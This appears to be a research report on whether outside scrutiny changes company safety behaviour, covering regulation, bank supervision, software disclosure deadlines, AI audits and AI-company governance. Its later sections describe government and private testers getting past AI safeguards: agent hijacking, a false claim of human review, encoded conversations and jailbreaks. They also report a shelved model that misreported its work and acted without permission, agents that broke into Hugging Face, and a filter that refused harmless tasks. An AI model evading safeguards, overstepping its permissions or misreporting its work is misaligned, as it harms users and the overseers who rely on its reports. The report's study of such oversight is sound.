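| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Total payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The intervals make a large loss of jobs unlikely, but the inspected firms could still have lost a noticeable amount of sales.

Cal/OSHA chose firms by lottery, but the researchers didn't have the list it drew from and had to build their own comparison group, so the study isn't quite a randomised trial. The Department of Labor's review of the study rates the evidence as moderate and points out that the comparison group might include firms that Cal/OSHA selected but never visited, because inspectors had some discretion. The inspected and comparison firms had similar injury trends before the visits, which makes a hidden difference between them less likely.

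If the estimates are right, inspections saved employers money. The average firm in the study had 34 employees and $25,253 a year in workers' compensation costs, so a 26% fall would save it about $6,600 a year. Levine estimates a total saving of $98,000 to $197,000 over five years, but most of that comes from an insurer's survey of executives, who guessed at indirect costs such as lost production. The study didn't measure what employers spent on the improvements.

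Even if the smaller figure is right, it is unclear why employers hadn't already made the changes. Some may not have known about a hazard until the inspector pointed it out, or may have paid little attention to safety until the visit. In either case, managers would have misjudged the risk, as in the earlier model.

### Publicising a violation

The California study compared inspected firms with uninspected ones, so it couldn't measure whether the threat of inspection makes all firms more careful. A change in federal policy let Matthew Johnson, who co-wrote it, study effects on companies that inspectors hadn't visited.

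In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about companies that were penalized at least $40,000 for breaking its rules (Johnson 2022). A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first gets a press release. Comparing what happened around workplaces just above and just below the cutoff is therefore close to a natural experiment.

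*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found that publicizing a company's violations led other workplaces to follow the rules more closely and have fewer injuries. Inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other companies within about three miles of the named company, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research. By comparison, a typical inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at the same workplace later.

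Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. A press release can influence every employer nearby, while an inspection mainly affects the workplace inspected. But OSHA still needs inspections to find the violations it publicises.

It's less clear whether publicity changes what the company OSHA names does. In an early draft, Johnson (2014) found signs of better compliance at these companies, but most of the estimates weren't statistically significant, and they varied with how close to the cutoff a company had to be for him to include it.

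Employers seem to have worried more about how their workers would react than how their customers would. They improved only where they faced a threat of union action, and local news coverage strengthened the effect. Much of the pressure came from workers acting on information from OSHA, so the policy may work less well where unions are weak or local newspapers have closed. It also helps that the people reading about the danger are the ones who could be hurt, and that they can strike, complain or leave.

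### Why more inspections did little in Gujarat

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe another trial they ran with the Gujarat regulator from the audit experiment. They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance with the pollution limits rose only slightly.

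Duflo and colleagues think the random visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator was free to choose, it visited the plants it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times a year, and half of all plants less than once a year. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's chosen visits did. The researchers fitted a mathematical model of this behaviour to the trial's results and estimated that the regulator's chosen visits cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would.

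Suppose one plant in ten is an extreme polluter, and that a visit cuts pollution by 50 tonnes at those plants and by nothing at the others. Random visits then cut pollution by an average of 5 tonnes each. If the regulator can guess which plants are extreme polluters well enough that three visits in ten reach one, the average rises to 15 tonnes.

Random assignment helped in the audit trial because plants could no longer choose their auditors. In the inspection trial, it kept the regulator from using what it knew to decide which plants to inspect. That knowledge was still poor, according to Duflo and colleagues, who found that better monitoring of pollution would reduce emissions. Inspectors with discretion may also skip a friend's factory, and the trial's average result can't rule out that risk in other places.

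California's inspections were also random, but they worked. One likely reason is that the California study compared a visit with no visit, at firms in dangerous industries that hadn't been inspected for at least two years, while the Gujarat trial measured the effect of adding visits to those the regulator was already making to the worst plants.

The companies' incentives also differed. A Californian employer that prevents an injury avoids some of its cost, while a textile mill that cleans its wastewater pays for equipment that mainly benefits people downstream. The mill has little reason to spend the money unless it expects a penalty, and the regulator rarely imposed serious penalties on plants slightly over the limit. No study has separated these explanations, but together they suggest that inspections change companies' behavior most when they reveal a problem the company would want to fix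 even without a penalty, or when a serious penalty is likely.

### Bank supervisors

Some overseers deal with the same company all year. Supervisors at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, meet bank managers often, read internal reports and give each bank a confidential rating. They can require a bank to fix a weakness by a certain date, and if it doesn't, they can fine it or limit its growth.

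Supervisors spend more time on riskier banks, so a simple comparison of banks would make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) avoids this problem by using differences between Federal Reserve districts. The Federal Reserve supervises banks through 12 districts, whose boundaries have stayed the same since officials set them under a 1913 law, and each district's staff pay most attention to its largest banks. In 2014, the largest bank in the St. Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A $20 billion bank would therefore get much more attention in St. Louis than in New York.

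One study used data from 1991 to 2014 to match banks at the top of their district with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. The top-ranked banks received roughly twice as many hours of supervision. Their share of bad loans was 15% to 25% lower, and their earnings were steadier, especially in downturns. They didn't grow more slowly or make noticeably less profit.

The study doesn't cover the biggest banks because there were no similar banks to match them with. The largest bank in the comparison had just under $100 billion in assets. Bank failures, the outcome that matters most to the public, were too rare to study. The researchers worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of the supervisors in question. They acknowledge that they can't rule out other differences between the matched banks, and that the study doesn't show which of the supervisors' actions had an effect.

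Other research cited in the same paper found similar results. When supervisors closed an office, nearby banks took more risk and made less profit. This suggests that having a supervisor nearby helps.

But a supervisor can be too close. State-chartered banks in the United States alternate between state and federal examiners, usually every 12 or 18 months, under a schedule that doesn't depend on the bank's condition. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same bank under the same rules. The data covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

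Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. After federal examinations, banks held more capital relative to their risks and reported more bad loans. Agarwal and colleagues think the federal examiners made banks admit to problems they already had, so the extra bad loans probably don't mean that the examiners made banks worse.

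This makes the share of bad loans hard to interpret as a measure of safety, because a strict supervisor may lower the true share while raising the reported one. Hirtle and colleagues found that closely supervised banks had steadier earnings, and so were further from failure, which is harder to explain by lenient bookkeeping.

States whose bank examiners were more lenient than federal examiners had more bank failures, and those failures cost more to resolve. A weak local economy could cause both the leniency and the failures, but leniency towards an individual bank also predicted severe trouble at that bank later.

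Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high, apparently because they worried that strictness would hurt the local economy, and where their agencies lacked money and skilled staff. They found no support for the common suspicion that the examiners hoped for jobs at the banks. Regulators can be captured without being corrupt, and a rule against taking jobs in the industry wouldn't have made these examiners stricter.

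### Inspectors who work at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further than the bank supervisors by stationing inspectors at the plants, usually at least two at each site. These resident inspectors walk around the plant, attend meetings and watch tests and repairs. The commission normally moves them after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too attached to the people they inspect.

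There is no good estimate of how much safer the inspectors make nuclear plants. Every American plant has inspectors, just as every one belongs to INPO, so researchers have no plants without them for comparison. Serious accidents are also too rare to show whether adding a third inspector would help. Inspectors' reports list the faults they found, but not how many the plant's own staff would soon have found anyway.

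Inspectors based at a plant can still miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors worked at the site.

The commission's headquarters could also have acted sooner. In late 2001 its staff wanted the plant to shut down by the end of the year to check for cracks, but the commission let it run until February. Its inspector general later concluded that wanting to spare the owner money had played a large part in the decision. This looks much like the leniency of the state bank examiners, except that it came from officials in Washington rather than the inspectors at the plant.

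### Officials who owned shares in the mines

Local officials in China had a more direct reason to be lenient in the early 2000s, when many of them owned shares in the coal mines they oversaw. If closing a mine for a month to repair the ventilation would cost its owners $1 million, an official with a 10% stake would lose $100,000 by ordering the closure. An official who never goes underground would also bear very little of the harm that the repair would prevent.

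After a flood at a coal mine in Guangdong province killed more than 120 people in August 2005, the central government ordered officials to give up their shares in coal mines within weeks, and thousands declared holdings. Coal-mine deaths fell from nearly 6,000 in 2005 to about 2,400 in 2010, according to official figures.

The order should not get all the credit for that fall, because the government also closed thousands of small, dangerous mines in these years, and officials could comply on paper by passing shares to a relative. The order also covered the whole country at once, so there were no unaffected officials for comparison.

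Research on collusion between officials and mines gives more reason to think the shares mattered. In *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, Jia and Nie (2017) found that death rates were higher when the central government left more of the regulation of mines to the provinces. The difference was larger where officials and mine owners could collude more easily.

Jia and Nie couldn't observe the secret deals, and they describe their result as a correlation. Local regulators might also have had less money or expertise, but that wouldn't easily explain why the increase was larger where collusion was easier.

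Fisman and Wang (2015) looked beyond mining in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*. They compared worker death rates at Chinese companies whose senior executives had held high government posts with those at companies without such connections. The rate was two to three times as high at the connected companies. A company's death rate also changed when its connections did, so the result doesn't only reflect which kinds of company hire former officials.

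In inspection records, regulators reported fewer major violations at connected companies than at others, except in years with a fatal accident, when the rates were the same. This suggests that connections helped companies avoid expensive precautions but did not protect them once workers had died. Well-connected executives often left after a fatal accident, and their companies' share prices fell.

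The link between connections and deaths was weaker in provinces where regulators needed to meet safety targets to win promotion. The prospect of promotion can therefore partly offset the influence of a connected company. But in a later paper on these targets, Fisman and Wang found that reported deaths bunched just below the permitted number. Some officials had apparently adjusted the figures, much as Gujarat's auditors reported pollution readings just under the legal limit.

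### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators sometimes let a company's own employees do part of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises engineers at aircraft makers to approve designs on its behalf. These engineers know the aircraft well, but the company controls their pay and careers. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all this work itself.

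Boeing's 737 MAX went through this system. Its new software, MCAS, could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could set it off. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. The Democratic majority on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* that at least four of the engineers who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test and that none of them told the FAA.

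The committee also obtained a 2016 survey in which 39% of the Boeing engineers who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The engineers may also have believed that later design work had dealt with the problem, but the FAA couldn't judge whether it had without knowing about the test.

Boeing withheld information from the FAA's own staff too. In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, worth more than $2.5 billion, the company admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided how much training airline crews would need. Those officials didn't know that Boeing had extended the software to low-speed flight, and they let the company leave it out of pilots' manuals. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

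Delegation doesn't explain every failure. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash happened less than five months after the first. The FAA had also delegated in some form for decades while flying became much safer, so one disaster doesn't show whether delegation does more harm than good on average.

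In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act on its behalf, and barred companies from interfering with their work. The agency had already taken back the job of certifying each new MAX as fit to fly. But in January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing workers had failed to put back the bolts that held the panel in place. The FAA had certified that plane itself, but by the time of a final check, the cabin wall covered the place where the bolts were missing.

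## Does outside scrutiny make companies fix known problems faster?

Boeing and the FAA had known about the fault in the 737 MAX's software for months when the second plane crashed, but Boeing was still working on a fix. In cases like this, outsiders can prevent harm by getting a company to repair a fault sooner, even if they had no influence on its earlier decisions.

Remediation time, the time from report to repair, directly measures how quickly companies fix known problems, but it leaves out faults that nobody reports. An outsider who looks harder and finds more difficult faults can also make a company's products safer while lengthening its average repair time.

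### Deadlines for software flaws

Software security has some of the best data, because outside researchers often find flaws in a company's products and record the dates. Project Zero, a Google team, looks for flaws in widely used software. Between 2019 and 2021, it sent about half of its reports to Microsoft and Apple and 16% to Google itself (Schoen, 2022).

Google's Project Zero team privately sends the software's maker (the vendor) a technical description of the flaw and gives it 90 days to release a fix (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the vendor meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise the team publishes at the deadline, which it can extend by 14 days if the vendor commits to releasing a fix in that time. When attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor gets only seven days.

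For over a decade, Google's researchers had let vendors decide when to publish flaws. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. A deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry, because customers will soon learn if it has left them exposed.

Publicly disclosing a software flaw seems to make vendors fix it faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied how quickly vendors released patches, which are updates that repair a flaw. On any given day, a vendor that hadn't yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day while the flaw was secret, half of such patches would arrive within about 69 days. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5%, half would arrive within about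 27 days.

Nobody chose at random which flaws to publish, so some of the difference may have another cause. For example, a flaw that is easy to find may become public early and also be easy to fix. Arora and colleagues found the same pattern in a second set of data, but they measured what happened after publication, while Project Zero's deadlines work mainly through the threat of publication.

Vendors have become faster at fixing the flaws that Google Project Zero reports. They took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier, according to *Organizations are addressing zero-day vulnerabilities more quickly, says Google* (Paganini, 2022). Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 57 reports from 2026 that vendors had closed by 3 November, in an average of about 48 days. That average could rise as vendors close the slower cases.

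A fairer measure counts only the reports that had already reached their 90-day deadline. Of the 46 such reports in 2026, vendors closed 37 (80%) on time and three more within 101 days, and six were still open. Five of those six concerned Android or Pixel phones, which are Google's own products, and two of the five were 231 days old. From February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 85% of flaws within 90 days and another 12% in the extra 14 days.

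Deadlines may not be the only reason for the faster repairs, since there is no comparison group of similar flaws without deadlines. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those that carry no deadline. If so, its figures overstate the improvement for users, because other flaws take longer to fix.

A fix doesn't protect users until it reaches their devices. A phone maker, for example, may take weeks to pass on a fix for code it gets from someone else. For 46 of the 57 closed reports, Project Zero doesn't know when the fix first protected a user's device. In July 2025, it began announcing the vendor and product within a week of each report, partly to help companies coordinate. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) expresses "mixed feelings" about the change.

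### The danger of helping attackers

The main objection to deadlines is that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Google replies that a real attack usually needs several flaws, while a typical report describes only one. In its view, anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have found another flaw to use instead.

That reply may be getting weaker. The Record reports that Google has since found a growing number of Chinese groups exploiting flaws soon after they become public, which suggests these groups now build and share attacks faster. Google has also sometimes judged early publication too dangerous. It extended the deadline in ten of about 2,100 cases. These included Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processor design, for which it extended the deadline to 216 days.

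Whether deadlines protect users on balance depends largely on how often attackers independently find the same flaws. Suppose researchers report 1,000 flaws, and deadlines cut the average repair time from 180 days to 60. Suppose also that 45 of the flaws become public before a fix exists, about Project Zero's long-run rate, and that attackers exploit all 45.

If attackers would find one in 1,000 of the secret flaws each day, the faster repairs keep them from exploiting more than 100 flaws, and the deadlines do more good than harm. That number falls to about 12 if attackers would find only one in 10,000 each day, and the deadlines then do more harm than good. Google says it can't know how often attackers have already found the flaws it reports, only that it happens regularly. AI tools that search for flaws probably make this more common, which strengthens the case for fast repairs, but they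 may also help attackers turn a published report into a working attack.

### Boards and product recalls

Directors can also press managers to act on a known fault. In *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, Wowak, Ball and colleagues (2021) analysed 4,271 recalls of medical products between 2002 and 2013 to see whether companies recalled defective products sooner after women joined their boards.

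Medical product companies with female directors announced the most serious recalls 28 days sooner than those with all-male boards, a 35% reduction, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows*. Citeline's *Want To Make Faster Class I Recall Decisions?* cites the same study's estimate that a 10% increase in women's representation was associated with recalls 16 days sooner. *Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety* (Post, Ketchen and colleagues, 2020) reports that recalls came sooner only when a board had at least two women.

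The study also concludes that companies with female directors hid minor defects less often. This is harder to establish, because nobody can count hidden defects directly, and a company that announces more minor recalls may simply have more minor defects.

Wowak and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, so permanent differences between companies can't explain the results. But a company may appoint women in the same year that it hires new managers or improves its quality checks, and either change could speed up recalls. The association between women on the board and earlier recalls therefore doesn't prove that appointing women caused them. Even if appointing women did lead to earlier recalls, the reason could be that the new directors were less close to the managers, in which case other independent directors might have the same effect.

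### A public test of face analysis

Companies have also repaired AI systems after outsiders published their faults. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. The systems made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women. The researchers gave the companies the results before publishing, much as Project Zero does with software flaws.

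Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018, about 15 months after the original measurements, and added systems from Amazon and Kairos. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
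| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first study's publication. The gap between them and the other two companies, Amazon and Kairos, suggests that being named mattered. But there are no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so their systems may have improved just as much from a worse start. The named companies also knew how the researchers had tested their systems, so they could have concentrated on doing well in that test.

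IBM had reported a much better result from its own test of the repaired system, an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar set of photographs that it had put together itself. The different photographs may explain part of the gap, but a company's own figure is a poor substitute for a second outside test.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for race and sex bias each year, and to publish the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

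Few employers seem to have published audit results or posted the required notice telling applicants about the hiring tool. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit results for only 18 and notices for only 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only some tools and employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether theirs are covered. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or uses no covered tool.

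Nearly all the published audits reported an impact ratio above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb cutoff in discrimination cases. The ratio is one group's selection rate divided by another's, so a tool that selects 30% of women and 40% of men has a ratio of 0.75. Employers whose tools did badly may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, just as some of Gujarat's dirtiest plants may have avoided filing audit reports.

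The companies in *Gender Shades* couldn't opt out in this way, because the researchers chose which ones to test and published the results themselves. New York's law also doesn't require employers to fix a biased tool. It relies on applicants and the public to react to the audits, which they will rarely see.

### Flaws that government testers reported to AI developers

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described flaws that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found in their systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the most precise repair time. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and software on a person's behalf, and found two security flaws. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent was using and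 impersonated the user on other websites.

CAISI first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

Private researchers also describe quick fixes. The security company Aurascape reported a flaw in a ChatGPT feature to OpenAI on 4 August 2025 and says OpenAI patched it within two weeks. In 2026 another company, Zenity, found a way to set up a hidden agent that obeyed an attacker's emails. Zenity disclosed the problem on 4 June and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June, according to SecurityWeek.

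These times are shorter than the 48-day average for Project Zero's reports, but OpenAI has an advantage. It runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can often change it without waiting for users to install anything. A phone maker can't do that, and neither can an AI developer whose model people have already downloaded.

The published cases may also be the fastest ones. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI gives no repair times for them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives no repair times at all. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* don't give the dates either, and refer readers to the companies' posts.

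The institutes clearly helped by finding flaws that the companies had missed. It's much less clear that they made the companies fix flaws faster, because neither company has published how long it takes to fix similar flaws that its own staff find. The work was voluntary, and the companies don't mention a public deadline like Project Zero's in their accounts of it.

### Patching a flaw or removing its cause

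A company can often finish a repair sooner by blocking one attack and leaving the underlying weakness in place. Anthropic reports making both a narrow repair of this kind and a broader one. Government testers got past its classifiers, which are filters that detect attempts to misuse a model, by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the text, and Anthropic patched this. The testers also found a way to encode harmful conversations so that the filters missed them, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

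The restructuring probably took longer, but it should also stop variations of the attack that nobody has tried yet. Ranking companies by repair time would favor the patch over the restructuring. Ordinary software has the same problem, and Project Zero has seen several first patches that were incomplete or created a new flaw. When a flaw is dangerous, a company should usually block the known attack at once and then work on the cause. Outsiders would therefore need the date of each step to judge how well the company responded.

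Sometimes the main fix is a filter. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 over a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, with a new filter that blocks such requests but also refuses harmless programming tasks more often, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports. Losing sales of a new model gave Anthropic a strong reason to find a quick solution. But a filter doesn't remove the model's ability to produce harmful answers, so anyone who gets past it can still get them.

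Repeated testing can show whether a repair works against new attacks. In 2025, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards, waited for OpenAI to strengthen them and then attacked again. OpenAI says that by the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to get past the safeguards, and that it set off many warnings while developing those techniques.

Outside testers don't always get to check whether the final fix works. In 2026 UK AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

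## Have investors and boards changed safety decisions at AI developers?

Some owners and directors can replace the people who decide whether to release a model, whereas government testers can report flaws but lack that power. At OpenAI and Anthropic, several of these owners and directors took up their positions mainly to make the company more careful.

### A grant that came with a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant-maker said at the time that he and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance, and that it expected the partnership to matter more than the money.

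Open Philanthropy's grant gave it little influence over OpenAI. OpenAI's backers had announced pledges of $1 billion in 2015, and Microsoft invested another $1 billion in 2019, about 33 times the grant. Karnofsky's influence came mainly from his board seat, which let him see internal plans and vote on them.

OpenAI did take some cautious steps while he was a director. In 2018 it published a charter that commits it to safe development, and in 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it worried about misuse. But Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI research executive, wrote most of the charter, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, and he might well have done so without an outside director on the board. OpenAI also set up its for-profit arm in these years, so the board seat didn't shield it from commercial pressure.

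Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI's board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it later that year and was one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman.

### The safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and sold products based on its models, so the reviews would sometimes require Microsoft to hold back a product it hoped to profit from.

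In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the safety board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that the board then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used an OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that small tests had included an early version of GPT-4 that the board hadn't reviewed.

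Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), adds that one of OpenAI's independent directors learned of the tests from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned them. Altman had also told the directors that the safety board had approved three contested changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

Microsoft already had the model and the users, and it seems to have faced no penalty for skipping the review. The tests probably hurt the directors' trust in Altman more than they hurt Bing users. Microsoft says an earlier version of the safety board did approve its first public product based on GPT-4, in early 2023, but the approval alone doesn't show whether the review made the product safer.

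### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with them. The directors had no legal duty to make money for shareholders.

People still disagree about why the directors dismissed Altman. Toner later said that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought against OpenAI and lost in May 2026, former directors also testified that Altman had misled them, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. But the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, concluded in 2024 that it was caused by a breakdown in trust, not by concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The two accounts overlap, because directors who can't rely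 on the chief executive's reports can't judge whether a release is safe, even if no particular release worries them.

Altman was back within five days. Microsoft, venture capital firms and OpenAI's staff had pressed for his return, and nearly all of the company's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. Time reported that many of them held valuable shares in the company, which was worth more than $80 billion, and that the dismissal put that value at risk. Toner and Tasha McCauley, two directors who had voted to dismiss him, left the board.

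The investors had no vote, but they could offer Altman and his staff jobs elsewhere. The directors could have kept legal control and still lost most of the company's employees. They also gave staff very little explanation, so a board that made a clearer public case might have kept more support.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the dismissal achieved the opposite of what the directors intended. They compare it with a dispute at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever gave independent directors, whom it couldn't easily remove, the job of protecting the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts followed, several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, and Unilever's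 market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand, which the directors had tried to prevent.

Fried told Gioino that Altman is still in charge at OpenAI, while the directors who cared about safety and many of the researchers who shared their concerns have gone. But some of those researchers might have left anyway, since Anthropic's founders had quit about three years before Altman's dismissal. Jan Leike, who left a senior safety post in May 2024, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a complaint he could have had under the old board too. Nobody can know what that board would have done about later releases if it had not dismissed Altman in 2023. The episode does show that directors who want to overrule a popular chief executive need the support of staff or another source of talent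 and money.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, and the computer scientist Zico Kolter became its chair. The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation and can halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on that power when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, managers decide whether a model is safe enough to release, the committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

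The committee has the formal power that outsiders usually lack, but it may not be independent. Gioino reports that Altman selected the current board and that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the board of the commercial company. A director who serves on both boards sees more of the business, but also hears more often from the managers whose decisions the committee reviews.

Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, announced on 9 September 2026 that he was joining the Foundation's board to serve on the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He writes that his joining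 neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

Christiano couldn't have voted on the launch of GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI began releasing the model six days before his announcement. The rest of the committee could have reviewed the launch, but we can't tell from the launch alone whether they approved it without changes, demanded more safeguards or left the decision to managers.

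On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to release the model in October, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks without help. But it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe.

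This is one of the clearest cases of a developer withholding a model that it had planned to sell, but it's much less clear who caused the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the decision was based on the company's own standards, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* gives the same explanation. Neither account mentions the committee. Managers may have made the decision themselves and told the committee afterwards, or they may have withheld the model because they expected the committee to veto its release. The public announcement would look the same in both cases.

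OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, so a purely financial owner might have made the same choice. Customers don't want a program that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The company had faced intense scrutiny and paused some training since July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and another incident would have been expensive. Waiting was also easier because OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, had just added two more models, and had others on the way.

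### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders wanted to avoid OpenAI's problems. According to Time, during OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't.

Anthropic has had five classes of shares since its listing in November 2026. Financial Express and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describe the rights the prospectus gives these classes.

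| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | The seven founders, through Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
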